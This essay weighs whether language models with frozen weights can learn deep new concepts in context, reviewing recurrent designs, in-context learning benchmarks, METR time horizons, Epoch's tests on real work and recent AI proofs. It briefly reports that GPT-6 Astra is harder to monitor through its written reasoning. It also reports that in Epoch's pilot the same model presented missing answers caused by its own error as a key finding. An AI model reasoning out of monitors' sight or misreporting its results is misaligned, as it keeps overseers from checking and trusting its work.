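A standard transformer passes results from its late layers back to its early layers only as text, but engineers can add other routes. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, the participant who sided with him asked what would happen if the first layer could access the last layer's results for the previous token, and imagined an optimist and a sceptic debating it. The optimist says that early layers could then start from concepts that took many steps to build. The sceptic replies that the first layer's weights have still never been trained on those concepts. The optimist answers that the weights only need to contain a rule for learning, and that the understanding builds up in the network's activations.

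Researchers have since built several such networks. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes one that passes the state of an upper layer to the layers that process the next token. It keeps the usual KV cache and needs only one forward pass per token. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) also builds recurrence into text generation, without extra runs through the layers for each token. COCONUT, an earlier design from Meta, can reason without words by feeding its final internal state back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. By Redwood Research's measure, 1,000 such steps make the computation 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

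Some other recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNets, gain much less. They carry a running state from token to token, but a parallel computation could produce the same results with only moderately more depth than a transformer needs. A persistent state is therefore not enough to get around Byrnes's argument, because results from late layers must also reach the early layers repeatedly.

| Design | How late results return to early layers | Premise of Byrnes's argument that it removes |
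|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with chain of thought | As words, with at most about 17 bits per token | None |
| Mamba and DeltaNets | As words | None, though each pass is somewhat deeper |
| Looped transformer, which runs its layers several times per token | As internal states, but only while it processes one token | That a pass has no more steps than the network has layers |
| COCONUT, Latent Recurrent Transformer and full-bandwidth transformer | As internal states, from one token or step to the next | That late results can return only as words |
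| Test-time training | Through changed weights | That the weights stay fixed |

Test-time training changes the weights, so it is not a counterexample to Byrnes's argument. The looped and state-passing designs keep the weights frozen, so they can be used to test whether frozen weights are the obstacle, as he argues. If such a network learned linear algebra from a textbook, the obstacle would instead be how little information a model can carry forward in words.

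Passing vectors instead of words also makes training easier in one respect. When a model picks a word, training can't send corrections back through that choice to the pass that made it, so reinforcement learning has to use a score for the result. Corrections can pass back through a vector, so training can adjust an early step according to how useful it was for a later one. This is relevant to Byrnes's doubt that training would ever find a good learning procedure for a recurrent network, but less so to his other doubt, that running such a procedure would take far too much computation.

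A recurrent state can also be unstable. When Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with an ordinary recurrent layer in their small regression network, the weight changes implied by the context no longer converged as examples accumulated. The newer designs add recurrence but keep attention, so they may avoid this problem. Another of Byrnes's readers expected a network that reasons in vectors to retain more than a network that reasons in text, but less than a network that updates all its weights.

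Outsiders can't tell whether the leading commercial models already work this way, because their developers don't publish the designs. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the company's earlier models. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant factor. Byrnes's argument from the number of layers may therefore not apply in its original form to every current model.

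## Tests of learning unfamiliar material from context

Nobody seems to have run the experiment Byrnes imagined, in which a capable modern model trained without any linear algebra is given textbooks on it. However, some developers have trained models only on old books and newspapers, so their training data contains no computer programs. Other researchers test ordinary models on invented material that cannot have been in the training data, such as the laws of a fictional country.

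### A model from 1930 writes Python

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Digital computers did not exist then, so anything the model does with a programming language should come from its context window.

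The researchers used HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and an English description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples, gave the model 100 attempts at each problem, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is generous, because a model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

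On the same test, the models trained on old text did far worse than models with the same designs trained on web text, which includes a lot of code, though larger ones did slowly but steadily better. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program already in the context. The best example involves a cipher that shifts each letter by five places, much like the one Chollet used to argue that models only fetch stored solutions. Given the function that encodes a message, the model had to write the one that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

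Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It seems to be more than copying, but people had been writing about ciphers for centuries before 1931, so the model only had to express a familiar idea in a new notation. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the model saw a handful of functions instead of a Python manual, and nobody had trained it to reason at length before answering, as developers do with current models.

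The 13-billion-weight model and its web-trained twin did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The twin answered more factual questions correctly, but about half of this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models therefore seem roughly comparable in general ability, and most of the gap in programming probably comes from the code in the twin's training data. This fits Byrnes's view that having knowledge in the weights matters a great deal, at least for models of this size.

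Three problems limit what we can conclude from the experiment:

- **Size.** Training took roughly 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, about a fifteenth of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. GPT-3 itself was far less capable of learning from context than today's models.
- **Scanning errors.** Software had to convert scanned pages into text, and it made many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.
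- **Leaks.** Some later text got into the training data, often because documents carried the wrong date. The model knows a little about the Second World War and the United Nations. Leaks would help the model, so they can't explain its low scores, but they could explain a surprising success.

The researchers hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, but it doesn't appear to have come out yet. They estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Wilkowski (2026) is less optimistic about size. In *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, he discusses another such model, with a cutoff of 1913, and notes that there is still too little historical text in a usable form to train very large ones.

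*Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) lists several smaller models of this kind, including GPT-1900. Its developer, Michael Hla, trained it on text from before 1900 and then gave it the experimental observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. According to Hla, it sometimes proposed that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but it was too small to reason about these ideas properly. Even these proposals are difficult to judge, because Newton had already suggested that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century physicists knew that all objects fall at the same rate. The person who wrote the prompts also knew the right answers, which makes it easy to steer a model towards them or to notice only the answers that sound right.

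### A map made of ordinary words

Small artificial tasks avoid most of these problems, because the experimenter can invent new material for every test. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed 16 unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid, or 25 on a 5 × 5 grid, and took a random path from square to square, writing down the word on each. The model saw only this list. If "lime" often came just before or after "cherry", the two had to be neighbours on the grid.

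Earlier work had found that a model's internal activity comes to reflect such a map. If *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of numbers that some layer computes for word *i*, and *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 for words that are neighbours on the grid and 0 for all other pairs, one can measure

Σ *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> ‖*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>‖² / Σ ‖*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>‖².

A low value means that neighbours on the grid have similar internal states. The value generally fell as the models read more of the walk, so they were building something like a map from context alone, using words whose usual meanings were unrelated to the grid.

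Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the models could use this map. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights could usually continue the walk with a neighbour of the last word. But performance dropped sharply when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to name the next word in its reply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the two and the internal map was just as good.

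In a harder test, the models saw a few pairs of words that lay two steps apart in a particular direction and had to complete a new pair. On the 4 × 4 grid, the open models got about 40% right, but a model could get 33% without a map by guessing among the unused words. The six example pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 words, and no word appears twice, so only three answers are possible. When the prompt included the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%. They could therefore learn the rule but couldn't apply it to a map they had to work out themselves.

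The researchers call such a map "inert". They suggest that making the new meanings available to the model's earlier layers might help. This is close to Byrnes's diagnosis that what late layers compute can return to the early ones only as text.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing before they answer, also did badly. They had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids. Written reasoning should be enough for a 4 × 4 grid, which has only 24 pairs of neighbours, so a model could list them, find the corners and draw the grid. The two Gemini models that the researchers examined further solved nearly every problem when given the coordinates. Telling the models that the words formed a grid also helped, though they still made mistakes.

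### Learning how to use the map

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues replied with *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They gave models up to 32 solved problems before the test problem. Each problem had its own walk and a different arrangement of words, so the model couldn't copy an answer. Scores rose for all nine models tested. They rose even when the solved problems used grids of a different shape.

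The demonstrations changed how the model stored the map and how much it relied on it, but they didn't improve the map. The researchers trained a simple detector to tell from a model's internal activity whether two words were neighbours. Given one pair of neighbours and one pair of non-neighbours, the detector for one small model picked out the neighbours about 78% of the time without demonstrations and 76% with 16 of them. Erasing the map from the model's activity did more damage, relative to erasing something random, when the model had seen demonstrations. This difference was statistically significant in 12 of 15 comparisons.

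With 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra answered more than 80% of the problems correctly. Much of the improvement across models comes from ruling out words that had already appeared. But elimination alone gives only 33% accuracy on the 16-word grids, and GPT-6.1-Terra did clearly worse when the researchers shuffled the order of the walk, which destroys the map but still allows elimination.

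This result weakens the earlier one as evidence for a ceiling. The weights were the same with and without demonstrations, so the models could already use a new map and needed only to learn from context when to use it. Byrnes's critic expected training to achieve roughly this on a larger scale. Byrnes could answer that the map, with 16 words and one kind of relation, is much simpler than linear algebra.

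### New symbols and long lists of rules

For *In-Context Algebra* (2025), Eric Todd and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of equations in which each letter stood for an element of a group, a set whose elements can be combined according to a few fixed laws. The letters' meanings changed with every list, so the weights could not store those meanings. The networks still filled in missing answers almost perfectly, and they also generalized to groups absent from training.

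The researchers found that the networks did this using three rules they had learned. If the list includes *ab* = *c* and order doesn't matter, then *ba* = *c*. If it includes *xe* = *x*, then *e* leaves every element unchanged, so *ye* = *y*. And if *ab* = *c*, then *ad* can't also equal *c* unless *d* and *b* are the same element.

The experiment therefore shows that a network with frozen weights can work with symbols whose whole meaning comes from the context. But the networks had trained only on this task, and every group obeys the same basic laws. Because they could learn those laws in training, they only had to learn each new group from the context, much as the students in the dark rooms learned new rooms.

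Large language models do worse when they have many rules to apply. In *RELIC* (2025), Jackson Petty and colleagues gave models an invented grammar and asked whether a string of symbols followed it. The models did well with small grammars, but even the best fell close to chance as the grammars and strings grew. Everything they needed was in the prompt, and the task required no new concepts, since computer science textbooks explain such grammars. The models seem to have stopped following the rules and started guessing from superficial features. An agent that could write and run a program would find the same task easy.

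Adrian de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) is a much broader study, which varied the tasks, the wording of the prompts, and the number and choice of examples. De Wynter concludes that learning in context does count as learning in the mathematical sense but generalises poorly to unseen tasks. With enough examples, the choice of model and the phrasing of the prompt mattered little, but it did matter if the test problems came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when the models used chain of thought. The models also scored very differently on formally similar tasks, which suggests that they were picking up regularities in the prompt rather than the underlying rule. However, the study tested earlier models, and examples alone are a poor way to teach a subject compared with a textbook, which also explains it.

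### Manuals and laws that experts made up

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from explanations. Experts wrote or collected 500 documents that contain knowledge models are unlikely to have seen. Some describe the legal system of an imaginary country or a new programming language, and others alter real facts or come from very specialised fields. Each document comes with several tasks, 1,899 in all. Preparing one document and its tasks took about 20 hours on average. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

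The researchers tested ten leading models, most from late 2025, and let them all reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the three best-known of these models solved.

| Type of task | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with specialised knowledge | 25.3 | 23.7 | 18.6 |
| Applying a system of rules | 23.7 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| Carrying out a procedure | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.4 |
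| Finding laws in data, or working in a simulation | 18.1 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| All tasks | 23.7 | 21.1 | 18.1 |

GPT-5.1 scored highest of the ten models, which averaged 17.2%. More reasoning time raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

These numbers are low partly because the scoring is very strict. Each task has a list of requirements, 16.6 on average, and an answer that misses any of them fails. If a model met each requirement with probability *p*, independently of the others, it would solve about *p*<sup>16.6</sup> of the tasks, so GPT-5.1's 23.7% corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.92. This is only a rough guide because failures tend to occur together, but a model can evidently learn most of what a document teaches and still solve only a quarter of the tasks.

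The reasons for failure are also mixed. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the document in over half of its failed answers, misapplied something in over 60%, and broke a formatting instruction in 35% (one answer can do all three). In one case, a model had to plan a delivery with an imaginary drone company's software. It correctly refused to use a function that didn't exist, but it left out a required safety request and didn't specify which drone should fly. This doesn't show that the model couldn't understand what a safety request was.

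*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) supports this reading. It traces about 17,500 of the benchmark's requirements to their origin and finds that the task or document states 72% of them outright. Twelve existing methods for helping models use long documents did little better than putting the whole document in the context window. So the weakness is not easy to fix with better prompts, but much of it comes from models overlooking requirements that are plainly stated.

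One part of CL-bench is closer to Byrnes's case. The benchmark's rule systems include invented mathematical formalisms, and most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks about them, while every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about regulations. A reader can find the relevant passage in a set of regulations and apply it, whereas a mathematical formalism builds on its own earlier definitions. Byrnes would predict this gap, but it could also arise because the mathematical tasks are harder for anybody. Comparing the models with people who had studied the same documents would help to separate the two explanations.

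The successes don't refute Byrnes either. The documents average about 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article, and an expert can't invent a whole science in 20 hours. The legal system of an imaginary country still has courts, contracts and precedents, so Byrnes would call a correct answer about it a new combination of familiar ideas.

### The same examples in the context and in the weights

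None of these tests shows whether changing the weights would have helped. A test of that has to give a model the same material both in context and through training.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT trained a model on each problem's examples before having it solve the problem, mostly with ARC puzzles. They turned a puzzle with four solved examples, for instance, into four practice problems, each with three of the examples in the context and the remaining one to solve. They made more by rotating and reflecting the grids. They then trained a small set of weight changes on these problems, had the model solve the real puzzle, and discarded the changes before the next puzzle.

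With this method, a model with eight billion weights solved 53% of the puzzles in a public set. Accuracy was up to six times that of versions trained on similar puzzles beforehand but not updated for each new one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks, a model scored 50.5% with ten examples in its context. Also updating its weights on the same examples raised the score to 57.8%. The examples were in the context in both cases, so the model hadn't learned everything it could from them by reading alone.

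Models can learn facts better from context than from training. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared the two methods in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), using invented facts that models couldn't already know. A model trained on a statement such as "A is B's mother" often fails when asked who A's child is, but a model that has the statement in its context can usually answer. Given the same data, models made more flexible inferences from context overall, though training worked better when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn in context.

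Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents gained more from transcripts than from weight updates, but did best on average with both. Taken with the results above, this suggests that weight updates help with skills that take practice, such as spotting how one grid turns into another, while context helps when a model has to combine new facts freely. A student of linear algebra needs both kinds of learning, because she has to know what the theorems say and become so used to matrices that she no longer has to think about them.

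However, all these experiments use a single short round of training. Byrnes's claim is about a very long series of updates that build on one another, and nobody has compared that with learning from context over an equally long period.

### Do the results apply to the models of late 2026?

If a small model can do something, a larger one of the same kind probably can too. So although *In-Context Algebra* used tiny networks, its results count against any claim that frozen weights can't handle new symbols at all. A model's failure is much weaker evidence about what later models can do. GPT-5's poor results with hidden grids appeared only about seven months before GPT-6.1-Terra's good ones, although the tests differed in that GPT-6.1-Terra had solved examples to learn from.

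The advantage of weight updates on ARC may also reflect the weakness of the models tested. OpenAI hadn't described any updates for individual puzzles when o3 passed 75% on the semi-private set, while the MIT model reached 53% on the public set with updates. The puzzle sets and model sizes differ too much for a precise comparison, but a strong model can clearly learn from a few examples what a weaker one learns only by training on them.

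The CL-bench scores above are about a year old, and newer models have probably improved, though perhaps unevenly, since GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below its predecessor. The best model on *CLBench-V*, a July 2026 test that includes images, scored only 0.28 out of 1, but the models named in the paper are open or mid-priced ones from Chinese developers.

All these tests are also limited, whatever the size of the model, because their new material is shallow. A hidden grid has one layer of new meaning, and a CL-bench document has perhaps a few. Byrnes expects trouble when new concepts build on other new concepts many levels deep, so even a perfect score on these tests would not refute his strongest claim.

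### How to run the missing experiment

A direct test would start by training two models of the same design, one on ordinary modern data and the other on the same data with one field and everything that depends on it filtered out. Both would then get the usual training in following instructions and reasoning at length, which talkie largely lacked.

Linear algebra is an awkward choice because it is used in physics, statistics, economics, computer graphics and most machine learning code. Removing all the text that uses it might make the model weaker in general. The developers could compensate by deleting an equal amount of unrelated technical text from the other model's data. A more isolated field, such as knot theory, would be easier to remove, but more of its ideas would come from mathematics the model already knows.

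The experimenters would compare five conditions on the same questions:

| Model | What it receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Field removed | Only the questions | Leaks and lucky guesses |
| Field removed | Textbooks in the context, with an immediate answer | What a single pass can absorb |
| Field removed | Textbooks in the context, with weeks of reasoning and note-taking | What a frozen model can learn |
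| Field removed | Training on the textbooks, exercises and its own worked solutions | What weight updates add |
| Field included | Only the questions | What ordinary training achieves |

Let *S*<sub>0</sub> be the score in the first condition and *S*<sub>1</sub> the score in the last. A frozen model that scores *S* with textbooks and time to reason has closed a share

*R* = (*S* − *S*<sub>0</sub>) / (*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>)

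of the gap. If the scores were 5%, 60% and 80%, for example, *R* would be 55/75, or 73%.

How *R* changes with depth matters more than its average. The experimenters should sort the questions by depth, meaning the number of new concepts each one builds on. In linear algebra, a question about diagonalising a matrix would be much deeper than one about adding vectors, because it requires eigenvectors, which in turn require matrices and vectors. Some questions should have no direct answer in the books. Byrnes predicts that *R* will fall towards zero on the deep questions, however long the model reasons. His critic's view implies that a sufficiently well-trained model could keep it high.

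The fourth condition, in which the model is trained on the textbooks, tests whether frozen weights cause the failure. If the model also fails after this training, the cause may instead be the small amount of text or the learning algorithm. The experiment should also include people who have never studied the subject and who get the same books for several months. Byrnes expects them to succeed where the frozen model fails.

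The hardest part of the missing experiment would be keeping the field out of the model's training. A filter that works on whole documents misses stray passages, as the dates in talkie's data show. Later training can bring in more, because developers often use other models as judges or conversation partners. Levine and colleagues used two versions of Claude this way and acknowledge that it influenced their model. Researchers would need to remove the field from any such model too, or check its output carefully.

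A large laboratory could afford to train both models. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training costs about $8 million per model, or $17 million for both, not counting staff, later training or failed attempts.

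If the model failed, the critic could still reply that nobody had trained it to learn this way. A larger experiment could address this by removing 20 fields instead of one. Reinforcement learning would then reward the model for mastering 19 of them from textbooks in its context, with the weights fixed during each attempt, and the test would use the twentieth. This would test Byrnes's second claim, that meta-learning can't produce real continual learning either, much more severely than the dark-room and slot-machine tasks have.

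## What long tasks and mathematical discoveries show

Nobody has yet trained the models that the linear algebra experiment needs. Meanwhile, existing models have begun to complete software jobs that take skilled people days, and since October 2026 they have settled several famous problems in mathematics. These tasks are far more difficult than finding neighbours on a hidden grid, but the results are harder to interpret because nobody removed the relevant knowledge from the training data.

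### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time experts in the relevant field typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself may need only minutes.

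To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. If a person needs time *t* for a task and the model's horizon is *h*, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. Suppose for illustration that β is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours. The model would then complete 87% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks shorter than about seven hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

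METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates from a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software and research:

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

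*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The average between 2019 and 2025 was seven months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon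 could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

Each row of the table is a different model with different weights, so the rise from 3.5 minutes to many hours came from retraining and new designs, not from any single model getting better with experience. The table shows how far each model got on an unfamiliar job, starting with only the instructions and its tools.

### Whether a long task requires learning

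Byrnes replies to such results that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks by recombining familiar things, without learning anything. His reply is somewhat persuasive because a time horizon is based on all the time a person spends on a task, including time spent learning. Suppose a programmer needs 27 hours for a job: 12 to learn an unfamiliar software library, 10 to write and test code, and 5 to devise an approach that nobody has tried. A model trained on material about the library can skip the 12 hours of learning, but METR would still count the job as 27 hours long.

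*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also provides direct evidence that the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how hard it is for models. It compares 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so a model can go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship is close to the steady rise METR assumes. Longer tasks do get harder for models, but the added difficulty could come from planning, checking or avoiding mistakes as easily as from forming new concepts.

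Breadth of reading can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 had presumably read about as much code as Byrnes's imaginary programmer (two billion lines), but its horizon was under four minutes, far too short for an eight-hour task. Later models were better trained, had much more practice through reinforcement learning and could reason at length before acting. Byrnes can accept this and say that these changes taught models to combine familiar things more skilfully. His claim then becomes that to do a long task, a frozen model needs wide reading and a great deal of practice, but no new understanding.

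In that form the claim is compatible with almost any horizon. Some other findings would separate his view from that of his critics:

| Possible finding | If frozen models only recombine what they know | If they can also build new understanding in context |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons on ordinary software tasks keep doubling | Expected | Expected |
| Horizons stop growing on jobs full of unfamiliar, interdependent ideas, but keep growing elsewhere | Expected | Unexpected, unless training neglected such jobs |
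| A capable model that has never seen code learns to program from manuals and completes day-long tasks | Unexpected | Possible |
| A frozen model invents a concept, builds several more on top of it and uses them all correctly | Unexpected | Expected |

Only talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, comes close to the case in the third row, and it is so small that its failure is weak evidence.

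### Work that has no answer key

METR's longest time horizons come from tasks that a program can score. Its November update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

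This failure may not be the ceiling, even though designing a good test seems to call for an original idea, because the scores are rising. METR places recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models of a year ago were clearly below it. The bar is presumably lower than producing something METR would use. A simpler explanation for the gap may be that models are weak at judgement because they have had little useful practice at it. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt, but it is hard to apply where nobody knows for months whether an idea was good.

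Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) included planning a research project and designing a graphic. Staff graded the results by the criteria they apply to human colleagues. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected.

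Two of the failures had quite different causes. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Anyone who has read about such experiments should know to check the token limit, and Byrnes's widely read programmer certainly would, so avoiding this mistake doesn't require a new concept.

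The other failure is more like Patel's problem with his podcast clips. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model produced a cluttered chart, while a designer at Epoch made a simple one. The examples were in the context window, but the model didn't pick up the pattern that made them good. Hong and colleagues found more generally that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning from examples.

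A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Byrnes would expect the reuse of ideas. The other two habits are harder to count as support for him, because a model that always submits its first draft doesn't show how well it could do. The tasks also involve subjects that people have written about extensively, so a model that recombined well should do well at them. If anything, Epoch's results suggest that models often fall short of what recombination allows. The range of tasks models can do has also grown quickly. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts,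 because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

Work inside AI companies seems to show the same gap between checkable tasks and ordinary ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own use of AI with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR figures from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, so the ratios are rough, but no plausible correction would remove a factor of 33.

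Byrnes would blame the unfamiliar ideas in a company's private projects, but the models may have lacked the right documents. A company could test this by giving the same model the same job with and without all the relevant records. The records should close the gap if the model had lacked information, but not if it couldn't make good use of them.

### The invariant subspace problem

Mathematics offers stronger evidence about new ideas, because a proof of an old conjecture must contain something that earlier mathematicians missed.

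On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The rule that turns (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*) keeps every point on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1) on that line, so the line is an invariant subspace. The problem concerns rules of this kind for infinitely long lists of numbers. One example is the shift, which turns (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …) into (0, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …). The shift keeps no line fixed, but it turns every list that begins with zero into another list that begins with zero, so these lists form a smaller invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians asked whether every such rule has an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space, other than the one that contains only zeros.

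The answer is no, and the paper constructs a rule with no such subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes rebuilding the version written for the proof checker Lean and passing it through three independent checkers. The audit also confirms that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, where lengths and angles behave as in ordinary geometry. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for the wider class of Banach spaces. The Hilbert space counterexample came from an internal Claude research model, according to Anthropic, whose researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

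The phrase "internal research model" leaves open whether Claude's weights stayed fixed during the work. If they did, a frozen model found something that experts had sought for decades. If they changed, the result is evidence for the power of weight updates and doesn't support the view that frozen models are enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it kept training on variations of each problem while it worked, so its successes were partly due to runtime learning.

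The proof may contain new concepts, but its materials are familiar. Go Check Yourself explains the new rule, in a passage for children, as a stack of tiny shifting blocks, and shifts are among the oldest examples in the subject. The paper's length also suggests that the proof doesn't depend on a long series of new ideas that build on one another, since five pages leave little room for the definitions and preliminary results each would need. That fits Byrnes's account of recombination, although a short proof can still contain one new idea that turns out to be important.

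The Lean version would allow a more exact answer. The audit counted 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items that the main results depend on, most of them presumably from Lean's existing library of mathematics. Lean records which items use which, so someone could exclude the library and measure the longest chain of new definitions, each building on the last. If the longest chain in such proofs stayed at two or three as the problems got harder, that would support Byrnes's view. A chain of 10 or 20 new and useful concepts would be hard to describe as a new mixture of old ones.

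### How much recombination can do

Other results from that autumn raise the question of how powerful recombination can be. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles other central conjectures in the field. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s.

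VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both become very long sums for larger tables. The determinant has a shortcut whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, even though it differs from the determinant only in its signs.

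If these proofs only recombine published ideas, then experts had those ideas for decades and failed to combine them. Blind search wouldn't have found the proofs either. With 1,000 known techniques, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose a sequence of five, and a computer that tried a million sequences a second would need 32 years. A system that finds the right sequence must have a good sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Earlier in the debate, this sense seemed to be exactly what books don't teach. Models may have acquired it through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

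So the ceiling argument may be right about where new concepts come from and still badly underestimate how much a model can do without them. Human mathematicians often introduce a concept because a problem seems unsolvable with the old ones. A model that can draw on many more known techniques at once than they can might solve the problem without the new concept.

These results don't refute what Byrnes wrote earlier in the year, that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, for all their achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frames. Answering a question that people posed in 1991 is different from introducing the matrix, which changed the questions that mathematicians asked. If mathematicians start using definitions from these proofs on unrelated problems, that would be evidence of a new frame. It will take time to find out, as it did with the matrix.

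Who contributed what will also matter. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes another November result, which a mathematician at Anthropic obtained with Claude's help. Any new concept in such a result may be the mathematician's. The result would then show that a model is useful to someone who can learn, which neither side disputes.

### Models that lead AI research

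AI research is a better test than a single proof in one respect, because each result changes what is worth trying next. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

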